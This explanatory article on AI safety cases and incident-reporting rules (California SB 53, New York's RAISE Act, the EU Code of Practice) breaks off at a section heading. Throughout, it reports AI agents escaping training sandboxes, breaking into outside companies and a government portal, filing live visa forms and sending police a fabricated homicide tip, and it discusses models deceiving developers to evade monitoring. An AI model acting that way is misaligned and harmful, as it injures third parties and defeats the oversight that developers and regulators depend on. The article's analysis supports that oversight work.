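# Non-Punitive Reporting and Peer Review in AI Safety-Case Regimes: Effects on Compliance

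## What is an AI safety-case regime, and what counts as compliance?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety-case regime is a set of rules requiring a company to write a safety case, have it examined, and keep it up to date. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries have since adopted it, including car making, healthcare and high-rise building (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Since 2024, researchers and some frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have been trying to adapt it to AI.

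A safety case is only as reliable as the information in it, and much of that information concerns the developer's own failures. Admitting them can lose the developer money and time and expose its trade secrets. Other industries have tried to reduce these risks through non-punitive reporting, in which a report does not lead to a penalty for whoever makes it, with stated exceptions. Some also use peer review, in which staff of comparable companies assess one another. It is not yet known whether either practice would raise compliance among AI developers, who compete hard and can gain by keeping quiet. No AI safety-case regime has run long enough for its effects to be measured, so most of the evidence comes from fields with longer records, such as aviation, medicine, nuclear power and environmental law.

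### A safety case in miniature

Suppose a developer wants to train a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. Training will take place in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. A very small safety case might run like this:

- **Top claim:** training this agent in this sandbox is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company.
- **Sub-claim 1:** the agent cannot reach the internet from the sandbox. *Evidence:* security engineers spent a month trying to break out and closed every gap they found.
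- **Sub-claim 2:** if the agent did get out, staff would stop it before it did damage. *Evidence:* in fifty staged escapes, the monitoring system alerted an engineer within twenty minutes every time.

An engineer then discovers that a misconfigured DNS server, which translates web names into network addresses, gives the agent a way out. This discovery is a defeater, meaning a fact or doubt that weakens or overturns a claim in the case unless it is resolved. Sub-claim 1 is false until someone fixes the server. Sub-claim 2 still holds, but it is now the only support for the top claim. The company also has to explain why a month of testing missed the gap, because the same cause may be hiding others.

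The numbers in this example are invented, but a similar defeater has occurred in practice. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a DNS misconfiguration to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A single incident can therefore overturn a claim about containment while lending some support to a claim about monitoring. Outsiders can't revise their confidence in either claim unless the developer tells them what happened.

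A safety case needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim, which newcomers tend to leave out. A month of failed break-outs supports sub-claim 1 only if the testers were at least as resourceful as the agent and tried the routes the agent could try. Feakins and colleagues fault one published template for AI cyber risk because it bases its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

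*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisors vouch for it. The miniature case above is a control argument. Inability is by far the simplest to defend, but it gets harder to claim as models improve. A developer who relies on control instead has to know every time a control fails, so incident reports matter far more to the case.

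### The company argues and the authority tests

Under a safety-case regime, the regulator sets an acceptable level of risk, and the company must explain how its particular system meets it. The regulator must then look for flaws in that explanation. Under a checklist, the regulator instead writes specific rules, such as that the sandbox must have no internet connection or that the logs must go back ninety days. The company shows that it has followed the rules, and an inspector can verify each item.

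Safety cases are attractive for AI because nobody knows enough to write a good checklist for systems that change every few months, and a company could follow a bad one exactly while running serious risks. But safety cases also make the authority more dependent on the company. An inspector with a checklist can look at the network cable herself, while an examiner of a safety case needs to know about failed tests, odd transcripts and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), which are all recorded on the developer's own servers.

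Another worry is that a company told to argue that its system is safe will do so whatever the evidence. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to AI safety cases on related grounds, arguing that they have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, from the start of design until the system is retired. They argue that AI safety cases have gone wrong by concentrating on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that passing its final tests is only one step among many. This answers Greenblatt only if bad news is actually recorded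 in the safety case throughout the system's life.

### Does any law require an AI safety case?

As of late 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require an AI safety case as such. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the US Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October. It also reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would require testing, openness about the findings and independent evaluation. These are some of the parts of a safety case, but the bill as described would not require the argument that connects them.

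Several existing types of document resemble a safety case. The most common is the frontier AI framework, a company-wide statement of how a developer will assess its models and keep their risks at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023, when METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, first proposed it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models released to the public and, in some cases, models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Such a framework describes a procedure for all of a company's models, whereas a safety case has to defend a claim about one of them.

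The EU's Safety and Security Model Reports are closer to safety cases, because each covers a particular model and must be updated when the facts change. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Some developers also publish risk reports, which set out the dangers they see in their models and their reasons for going ahead. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their own frameworks, though a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment at any time.

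The most direct call for a safety-case rule has come from a developer, OpenAI. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores), with a full safety case as the ideal. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, someone outside the training team would write a dissent looking for weaknesses in the case, several senior leaders would each hold a veto, and a newly found flaw that could invalidate the case would trigger a plan to pause every related run. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

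By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as a process the company had introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The dissent and the pause plan are sensible ways to look for defeaters. But the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and the oversight bodies it names are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, so it has a safety-case process without a regime around it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, but left open who would enforce this and what part governments would play.

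### Where the information can go

A developer that finds a DNS gap in its sandbox could tell several audiences, and people often call all of these disclosures "transparency" without distinguishing between them.

A company could report to an authority. This is a one-way notification, usually a legal duty, made when an event meets some definition of an incident (broadly, an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that its developer had set). Or the company could take part in data exchange, in which companies continually share safety information with one another, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes one such agreement, which the forum's member companies signed in March 2025.

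Reviews differ from both because people from outside the company do the checking. In peer review, the reviewers work for comparable companies or for a body those companies fund. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Its work would count as peer review only if it assessed its members as well as writing standards for them. In third-party review, the assessor is neither a competitor nor the regulator. OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors on 16 November 2026 and described their work as complementing its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they had less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

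These channels can interfere with one another. The Frontier Model Forum argues that if telling a competitor about a flaw creates a duty to report it to the government, companies will rationally tell their competitors less. The forum represents the companies that would have to report, so it is likely to favor narrow duties. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a regulator designing a reporting duty would have to deal with it.

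### Filing, candor and safe conduct

"Compliance" with a safety-case regime can mean that a company files what is due, that it tells the whole truth in what it files, or that it operates as safely as the rules require.

In the DNS example, suppose a developer reports, on time and on the right form, that an agent made an unauthorized network request and that engineers have closed the gap. If it omits that the same thing happened in forty earlier runs, it has filed a report but has not been candid. A second developer discloses all forty-one cases but acts unsafely by restarting training in the same sandbox. A third fixes everything immediately and tells nobody, which makes its own operation safe but leaves every other developer with the same DNS setup exposed.

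Filing is the easiest of the three to observe, and failure to file is the easiest to punish, so filing rates offered by a regulator as proof of success deserve suspicion. A policy can improve one kind of compliance and damage another. Heavy fines for late reports, for instance, could produce prompt reports with very little in them.

Counting reports does not get around this. The number that reaches an authority is a product:

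*reports = incidents that occur × share the company detects × share of those it reports*

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year, detects 40% of them and reports a quarter of those it detects. The regulator receives 10 reports. The next year it receives 24. Incidents may have risen to 240 while the detection and reporting rates stayed the same, or they may have fallen to 60 while the developer detected 80% of them and reported half of those. The two cases call for opposite responses, but the regulator can't distinguish them by the number of reports alone.

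Detection has been changing quickly. OpenAI now monitors all of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, Business Today reported. The company also tested the new monitoring on records of the July 2026 incident, in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it already knew about, so the result probably overstates how well the system works. Even so, a rise in OpenAI's reported incidents after such a change would be weak evidence that its models had become more dangerous.

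The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how it defines an incident. thezvi proposes that OpenAI log a misalignment incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. A company that adopted this rule would look much worse than a rival that logged only successful attempts. The Frontier Model Forum points out that companies interpret vague definitions differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

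An independent estimate of how much goes unreported helps in interpreting a rise in reports. A 2015 study by Dolbeer, cited in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the federal aviation regulator's reporting systems. If that share stays high, a rise in reports probably means more collisions. Without such an estimate, it makes sense to look at severity. If reports of minor incidents and near misses go up while serious harms, which are harder to hide, stay level or fall, greater honesty or better detection is the likelier explanation.

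### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power and aviation to dams and pesticides, and described the design of any such system along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outside parties, companies, their employees, governments |
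| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What the recipient does next | Share the information, disclose it, audit, or take regulatory action |

The choice of goal constrains most of the other choices. Wei and Heim find that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. For example, people will voluntarily report little to a regulator if they expect a fine. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning, modeled on aviation's, and another through which citizens' complaints can lead to audits. They selected their cases deliberately and compared designs without measuring results, so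 their finding shows that regulators seldom combine the goals but does not establish that a combined system must fail.

This problem is harder for safety cases than for incident reporting in general. The authority wants to hear about the DNS gap so that the developer can improve its argument, but it may also have to use the same report to decide whether training can continue. Separate channels for learning and for such decisions protect the reporter. However, if the authority cannot see what is reported in the learning channel, it may be reviewing a safety case that rests on a claim the company's own engineers already know is false.

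## What must AI developers report, and what did they report in 2026?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require AI developers to report certain incidents to an authority. Only the Californian and European rules applied during 2026, and California's did not cover the year's best-known incident.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) came first. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly sent its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, to the governor on 26 June. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes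 the three state laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice.

In Europe, the duty to report comes from the EU AI Act, and the Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for lab staff, summarizes the Code's deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, and must show its compliance with the Act in another way.

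Penalties vary more across jurisdictions than the duties do. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists New York's fines, and Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the EU's fines. For Illinois, the bill tracker BillTrack50 lists civil penalties but no right for individuals to sue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
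| Trigger | "Critical safety incident": death, injury or catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer | Same definition | Same definition | Serious harm to people, rights, property, environment or infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 days (infrastructure), 5 (cybersecurity), 10 (death), 15 (other serious harm) |
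| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the summary by Kodama and Chen |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
| Near misses | Only if the model deceives its developer | Same | Same | Not among the listed categories |
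| Internal use | Covered if the incident meets the trigger; periodic risk summaries | Same | Same | Unclear, though OpenAI notified the EU of an incident in an internal test |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Restricted access to reports on internal use | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Authorities may share with foreign governments under confidentiality agreements |
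| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Civil penalties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for signatories; enforcement from August 2026 |

The states apply these duties to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Europe's threshold is a tenth of that, so its rules cover more companies.

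Most of the difference in coverage comes from the phrase "critical safety incident". The three states define it identically, and an event qualifies if it fits any of four descriptions:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces.)
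- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

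Under these definitions, only deception of the developer can be reportable without an injury or a catastrophe. A thief could copy a frontier model's weights, and the developer would have no duty to report it if no one had yet been physically harmed. California's lawmakers evidently considered wider wording. SB 53's whistleblower chapter counts weight theft that leads to property damage, but that definition only helps determine which employees the law protects.

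### What the penalties punish

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own frontier AI framework. The law does not punish a developer for having an incident. New York's fines apply to the same four failures.

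*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains the theory behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the claims. A framework would be worthless under this scheme if the company could ignore it, so breaking it has to carry a penalty.

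A company that reports honestly can face the same penalty. Suppose a developer's framework promises that monitoring will run during every test of a dangerous capability. An engineer leaves it off, and a model deceives the staff in a way that meets the definition of a reportable incident, so the developer must report it to California. If the report mentions the monitoring, the developer admits to breaking its framework, and nothing in SB 53 stops the attorney general from using that admission to seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer hides the incident and someone finds out, it faces up to $2 million, for breaking the framework and for failing to report.

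A developer may find a minimal report more attractive than either course. Such a report gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies, describes it in a sentence or two and leaves out the monitoring. This meets the duty to file and hides the breach, although a court might later call the omission misleading. SB 53 protects mistaken statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that protection doesn't help a developer whose accurate report reveals a violation.

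None of this is non-punitive reporting, though the fines in California are small. A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. I expect the effect on frameworks to matter more than the fine itself, because a developer that is fined for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section covers only large frontier developers, as does New York's. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the training threshold must therefore report these incidents but faces no fine under either section if it doesn't.

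Who receives the report also matters. California developers report to an emergency-services office, which is separate from the attorney general who brings the penalty cases. That separation is limited, because SB 53 lets the attorney general pass incident reports on to other agencies, which implies that the attorney general will receive them. Illinois has no such separation, because its law requires developers to report to the emergency agency and the attorney general at the same time.

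### The federal position

In October, Congress had passed no AI law and Anthropic's proposed bill was still a draft, so federal action came from the executive branch. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that month that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, on about 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out a reporting process. Hoefer mentions no statute behind the demand and no penalty for ignoring it. Until Michael's process exists, developers also have no fixed point from which to measure "immediately".

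On 16 October, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices are voluntary and use the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence".

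Their definitions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out, are much wider than the states'. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight. A control near miss is an event that fell short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Neither definition requires a death or, as Hoefer points out, any effect on people outside the company.

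The word "uninstructed" excludes cases where an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. That makes sense for studying agents that depart from their orders by themselves, but a developer's safety case has to deal with both problems, since the difference matters little to the victim.

Under the practices, developers should first meet their legal reporting duties and then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. They should also keep model weights, logs and records of rejected actions so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did. The result looks a little like Wei and Heim's suggestion of a mandatory channel for accountability and a voluntary one for learning. But the federal and state governments did not plan it that way, and a company has no assurance that what it tells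 NIST will not be used in an enforcement case. National Law Review expects the voluntary practices to become a standard for judging reasonable conduct, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. A company that follows this advice may share very little of what it learns from an incident.

Voluntary federal guidance could gain legal force through the state laws. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and failing to do so violates SB 53. The October practices probably don't qualify, because they let developers choose whether to share with NIST, but a later version might. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines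 AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its core guidance on incident response and to examine what AI incident reports should contain.

### Six cases from 2026

In each of the cases below, an AI system under test or in development affected an organization that had no part in the exercise.

- **Hugging Face.** OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the company's systems.
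- **Australian Medicare portal.** OpenAI's agents breached a portal that belongs to Services Australia, a government agency.
- **Anthropic's evaluations.** Models breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up wrongly.
- **Google's test.** Gemini breached three companies.
- **Visa forms.** An Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete applications to a live US State Department site. The department processed none of them.
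- **Philadelphia police tip.** An Anthropic model sent the police a fabricated tip about a homicide.

The dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident. The dates of the two public announcements come from Arnold and Llerena (2026), *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's misconfigured tests went back to April. Hoefer covers the visa forms and part of the police tip. Most of the remaining intervals come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga. A dash marks a date missing from all of these accounts.

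| Case | Event | Developer detects it | Notice to those affected or to government | Publication | Who revealed it | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | EU authorities, by 18 September | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then OpenAI | 3–5 days; 8–10 for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | — | — | 84 days after the event | By October | OpenAI notified Australia | — |
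| Misconfigured evaluations (Anthropic) | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Gemini test (Google) | May | — | — | About four months later | Google confirmed it | About four months |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | — | Anthropic told the government; date — | By 9 October | Anthropic | Up to 131–161 days for the earliest |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | About 28 September | Early October | By 9 October | Anthropic | Up to 83 days |

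The police tip is the only case with a reasonably full set of dates. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and at most 11 more to tell the police and the public. The police complained that detecting and reporting it took roughly two months. A strict legal deadline would have made little difference, because California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois start, at the latest, when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. In this case, those periods would have started in late September.

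Starting the reporting deadline at discovery is fair to a company that could not have known about an incident, but it also benefits a company that would rather not look for one. New York and Illinois address part of this problem, since a developer that already has the facts can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion, but neither law's deadline addresses a developer that never reads its logs.

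Hugging Face's timeline was quite different because the victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion itself. It announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were likely responsible, and OpenAI went public the next day. The police in Philadelphia had no comparable way to tell that a fabricated tip came from an AI model.

Late notice also deprives victims of evidence. TechRadar says logs are typically kept for 90 days. If so, Australia had six days left before its logs were deleted when OpenAI notified it, and anyone affected by Google's test in May who first heard of it four months later had probably lost the records needed to check Google's account. The TechRadar writer works for an intrusion-detection company, so he has an interest in stressing this, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

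None of the accounts says that a mandatory report brought these events to public attention. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara published on 18 September, says the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. The developers deserve credit for some of these disclosures. Anthropic itself told the US government about the visa forms, and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported on the company's own announcement of the breaches. Anthropic said in its defense that testing happens before release because nobody yet knows what a model can do. That is reasonable, but the same uncertainty is a good reason to make test incidents reportable.

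### The incidents nobody has counted

These six cases can't show how often developers report, because they exclude incidents that never came to light. They can't show the typical delay either, and the known delays are likely shorter than the true average. For example, a tip that a model sent in July and nobody had noticed by November would have a longer delay than the one in Philadelphia, but it would not be in the table.

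Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Anthropic accounts for three of the six cases, but the number of known incidents depends on how well a company detects incidents and how openly it discloses them, as well as on its conduct.

A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorized actions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, but its own tally suggests the number is more likely over 80. The gap may come largely from dividing one disclosure into several events, since the higher tally also relies on lab reports and documented instances. It therefore doesn't establish that the labs disclosed fewer than 40% of their incidents. The share that reached outsiders is also doubtful, because a company that an agent breaks into has good reason to complain, while no outsider witnesses misbehavior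 confined to the developer's servers.

A direct request for the missing number has so far failed. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the breaches it had disclosed in July. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had released no logs and had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container. Anthropic could have been more forthcoming, but it could not have given a complete count of unauthorized actions of every kind, because it had not yet detected the Philadelphia tip. The tip was already 46 days old, and the company would not detect it for nearly four more weeks.

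The California Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymized totals, which may not help much. The definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that the report could accurately record none for a year in which AI agents broke into several companies.

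### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. That view is understandable given the text of SB 53. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach could qualify only under the law's description of a model deceiving its developer.

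Arnold and Llerena took that description apart in the days after OpenAI's announcement. An incident has to pass three tests at once:

1. *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.* Arguably it did, since the agents got around restrictions and tried to complete the evaluation with stolen information. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and the public facts did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.
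2. *This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.* The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure offensive cyber skills in a closed setting. It had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company, so this test is arguably met.
3. *The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability does raise the stakes, but a breach with little financial damage and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

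They object most strongly that a developer must establish whether the model really deceived anyone, and whether the risk of catastrophe really rose, before it knows whether it has to report. A report ought to help the authorities answer those questions. The developer also makes the first judgment alone, so if it decides that an incident doesn't qualify, the state may never learn of the incident.

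A narrow trigger would spare an emergency-services office with few AI specialists from having to sort through many reports of minor events, such as an agent trying to open the wrong file. It would also let a developer's engineers deal with a crisis instead of filling in forms. Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting is burdensome, but argue that a duty this light can cover far more events. They would keep rapid deadlines for the most serious cases and let companies report many others later, periodically or in aggregate. Their argument seems right for an event like the Hugging Face breach. For lesser events, it depends on whether anyone at the receiving office has the time and skill to find the few reports that matter.

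The European rules use different categories. One category in the Code of Practice is serious cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day reporting deadline and, in Kodama and Chen's summary, no minimum number of casualties. A break-in at another company fits this category fairly well. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident, but does not say whether the company believed it had to. Whether it had to is uncertain, partly because the breach occurred in an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. GovAI recommends that American and European policymakers extend mandatory reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which suggests that it does not think the existing rules reliably cover them.

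The other five cases would probably have fallen outside California's definition as well. The Philadelphia tip involved deception of the police, but the statute counts only deception of the developer. The visa applications involved no obvious deception. Both seem to be control incidents under the federal definition, since the agencies give unauthorized communication with outside parties as an example. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations are harder to classify, even under the federal definition. According to TechRadar, the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, so if they were instructed to attack the targets they encountered, it is debatable whether the attacks were "uninstructed".

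### What a report has to contain

Broadening the definition of a reportable incident would bring in more reports without making them more informative. A Californian report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four requirements for New York. If the developer learns more later, SB 53 allows but does not require an amended report.

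Under the Code of Practice, signatories must report considerably more. They must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to Kodama and Chen, these reports must include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, any patterns the company has noticed since release, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends.

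The difference matters a lot for a safety case. If a safety case claims that an agent can't leave its sandbox and the agent escapes, a reviewer who receives a Californian report learns that the claim failed once. Arnold and Llerena list questions she would need answered to judge whether the repaired version deserves any confidence, several of which they take from the researcher Stephen Casper. These include how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressures the task put on the model, how long detection took, and whether anything similar had happened before. The EU's root-cause analysis should answer some of these questions, but California's short and plain statement probably won't.

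GovAI also identifies gaps in the EU's rules, which don't require an independent outside investigation of an incident or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends both, along with rules on which data a developer must preserve and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator. Better tracing could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but OpenAI didn't say whose agent it was until five days after Hugging Face's own announcement. GovAI also wants reporting to cover near misses and proposes trials of safe harbors for candid early reports.

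SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't extend this permission to the periodic summaries in which large developers assess the risks of using their models internally. Illinois's law has the same omission. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because those summaries are among the most likely places for evidence relevant to national security to appear, and federal agencies are better equipped than a state emergency office to act on it.

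California would need new legislation to change its definition of "critical safety incident." Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology recommends updates each year to the terms that decide which models and companies the law covers, but "critical safety incident" is not among them. New York's law is more flexible. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* shows that from January 2027 the new office may consider additional reporting requirements, including information from after a critical safety incident. The office could use that power to ask for root-cause analysis, which California does not require.

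## When does it pay a company to report its own failure?

A developer that discovers an incident in its own systems usually knows something the regulator doesn't, and must decide whether to report it. Economists have studied this decision since the early 1990s, mostly for polluting factories. Their basic result is that a regulator can get companies to confess without weakening deterrence if confessing costs slightly less than a company would expect to pay for keeping quiet. Some of the result's assumptions fit AI developers badly, and relaxing them changes which policies look promising.

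### A discount for confession

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the standard model. A company can gain by doing something harmful, such as dumping waste. The regulator inspects each company with probability *p* and fines the guilty ones *F*. A company that cares only about its average costs will dump waste if it gains more than the expected fine, *pF*. If *p* is 10% and *F* is $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000.

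Suppose the regulator offers a smaller fine, *r*, to companies that confess. If *r* is $99,000, every guilty company does better by confessing. Dumping still costs almost $100,000, so companies have nearly as much reason to avoid it as before, but the regulator no longer has to inspect those that have confessed. Say it oversees 1,000 companies, 300 of them dump waste, and an inspection costs $20,000. Inspecting 10% of all the companies costs $2 million. If the 300 confess, the regulator inspects only 10% of the other 700 and saves $600,000. Companies that dislike risk also gain, because they swap a small chance of a large fine for a small fine they are certain to pay.

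The discount in this example is 90%. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small to make confession worthwhile, and gave this as one reason so many offenders stay silent. They also argued that the discount should shrink as the authorities gather evidence. When Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, a confession would have ended the search. By this reasoning, that confession would have deserved a much larger discount than one made after investigators had traced the agent.

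These savings are limited because the regulator has to process every report, including those from companies it would never have inspected. It also saves little if it has to post people to watch everyone anyway, as traffic police do. An evaluator stationed permanently inside an AI developer costs the same whether or not the developer reports. In a safety-case regime, I doubt that fewer inspections would be the main benefit. A reported sandbox escape is a defeater for the developer's safety case, so the regulator would probably want to examine that developer more closely, and it would value the report mainly for the information.

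### Adding secrecy and exposure

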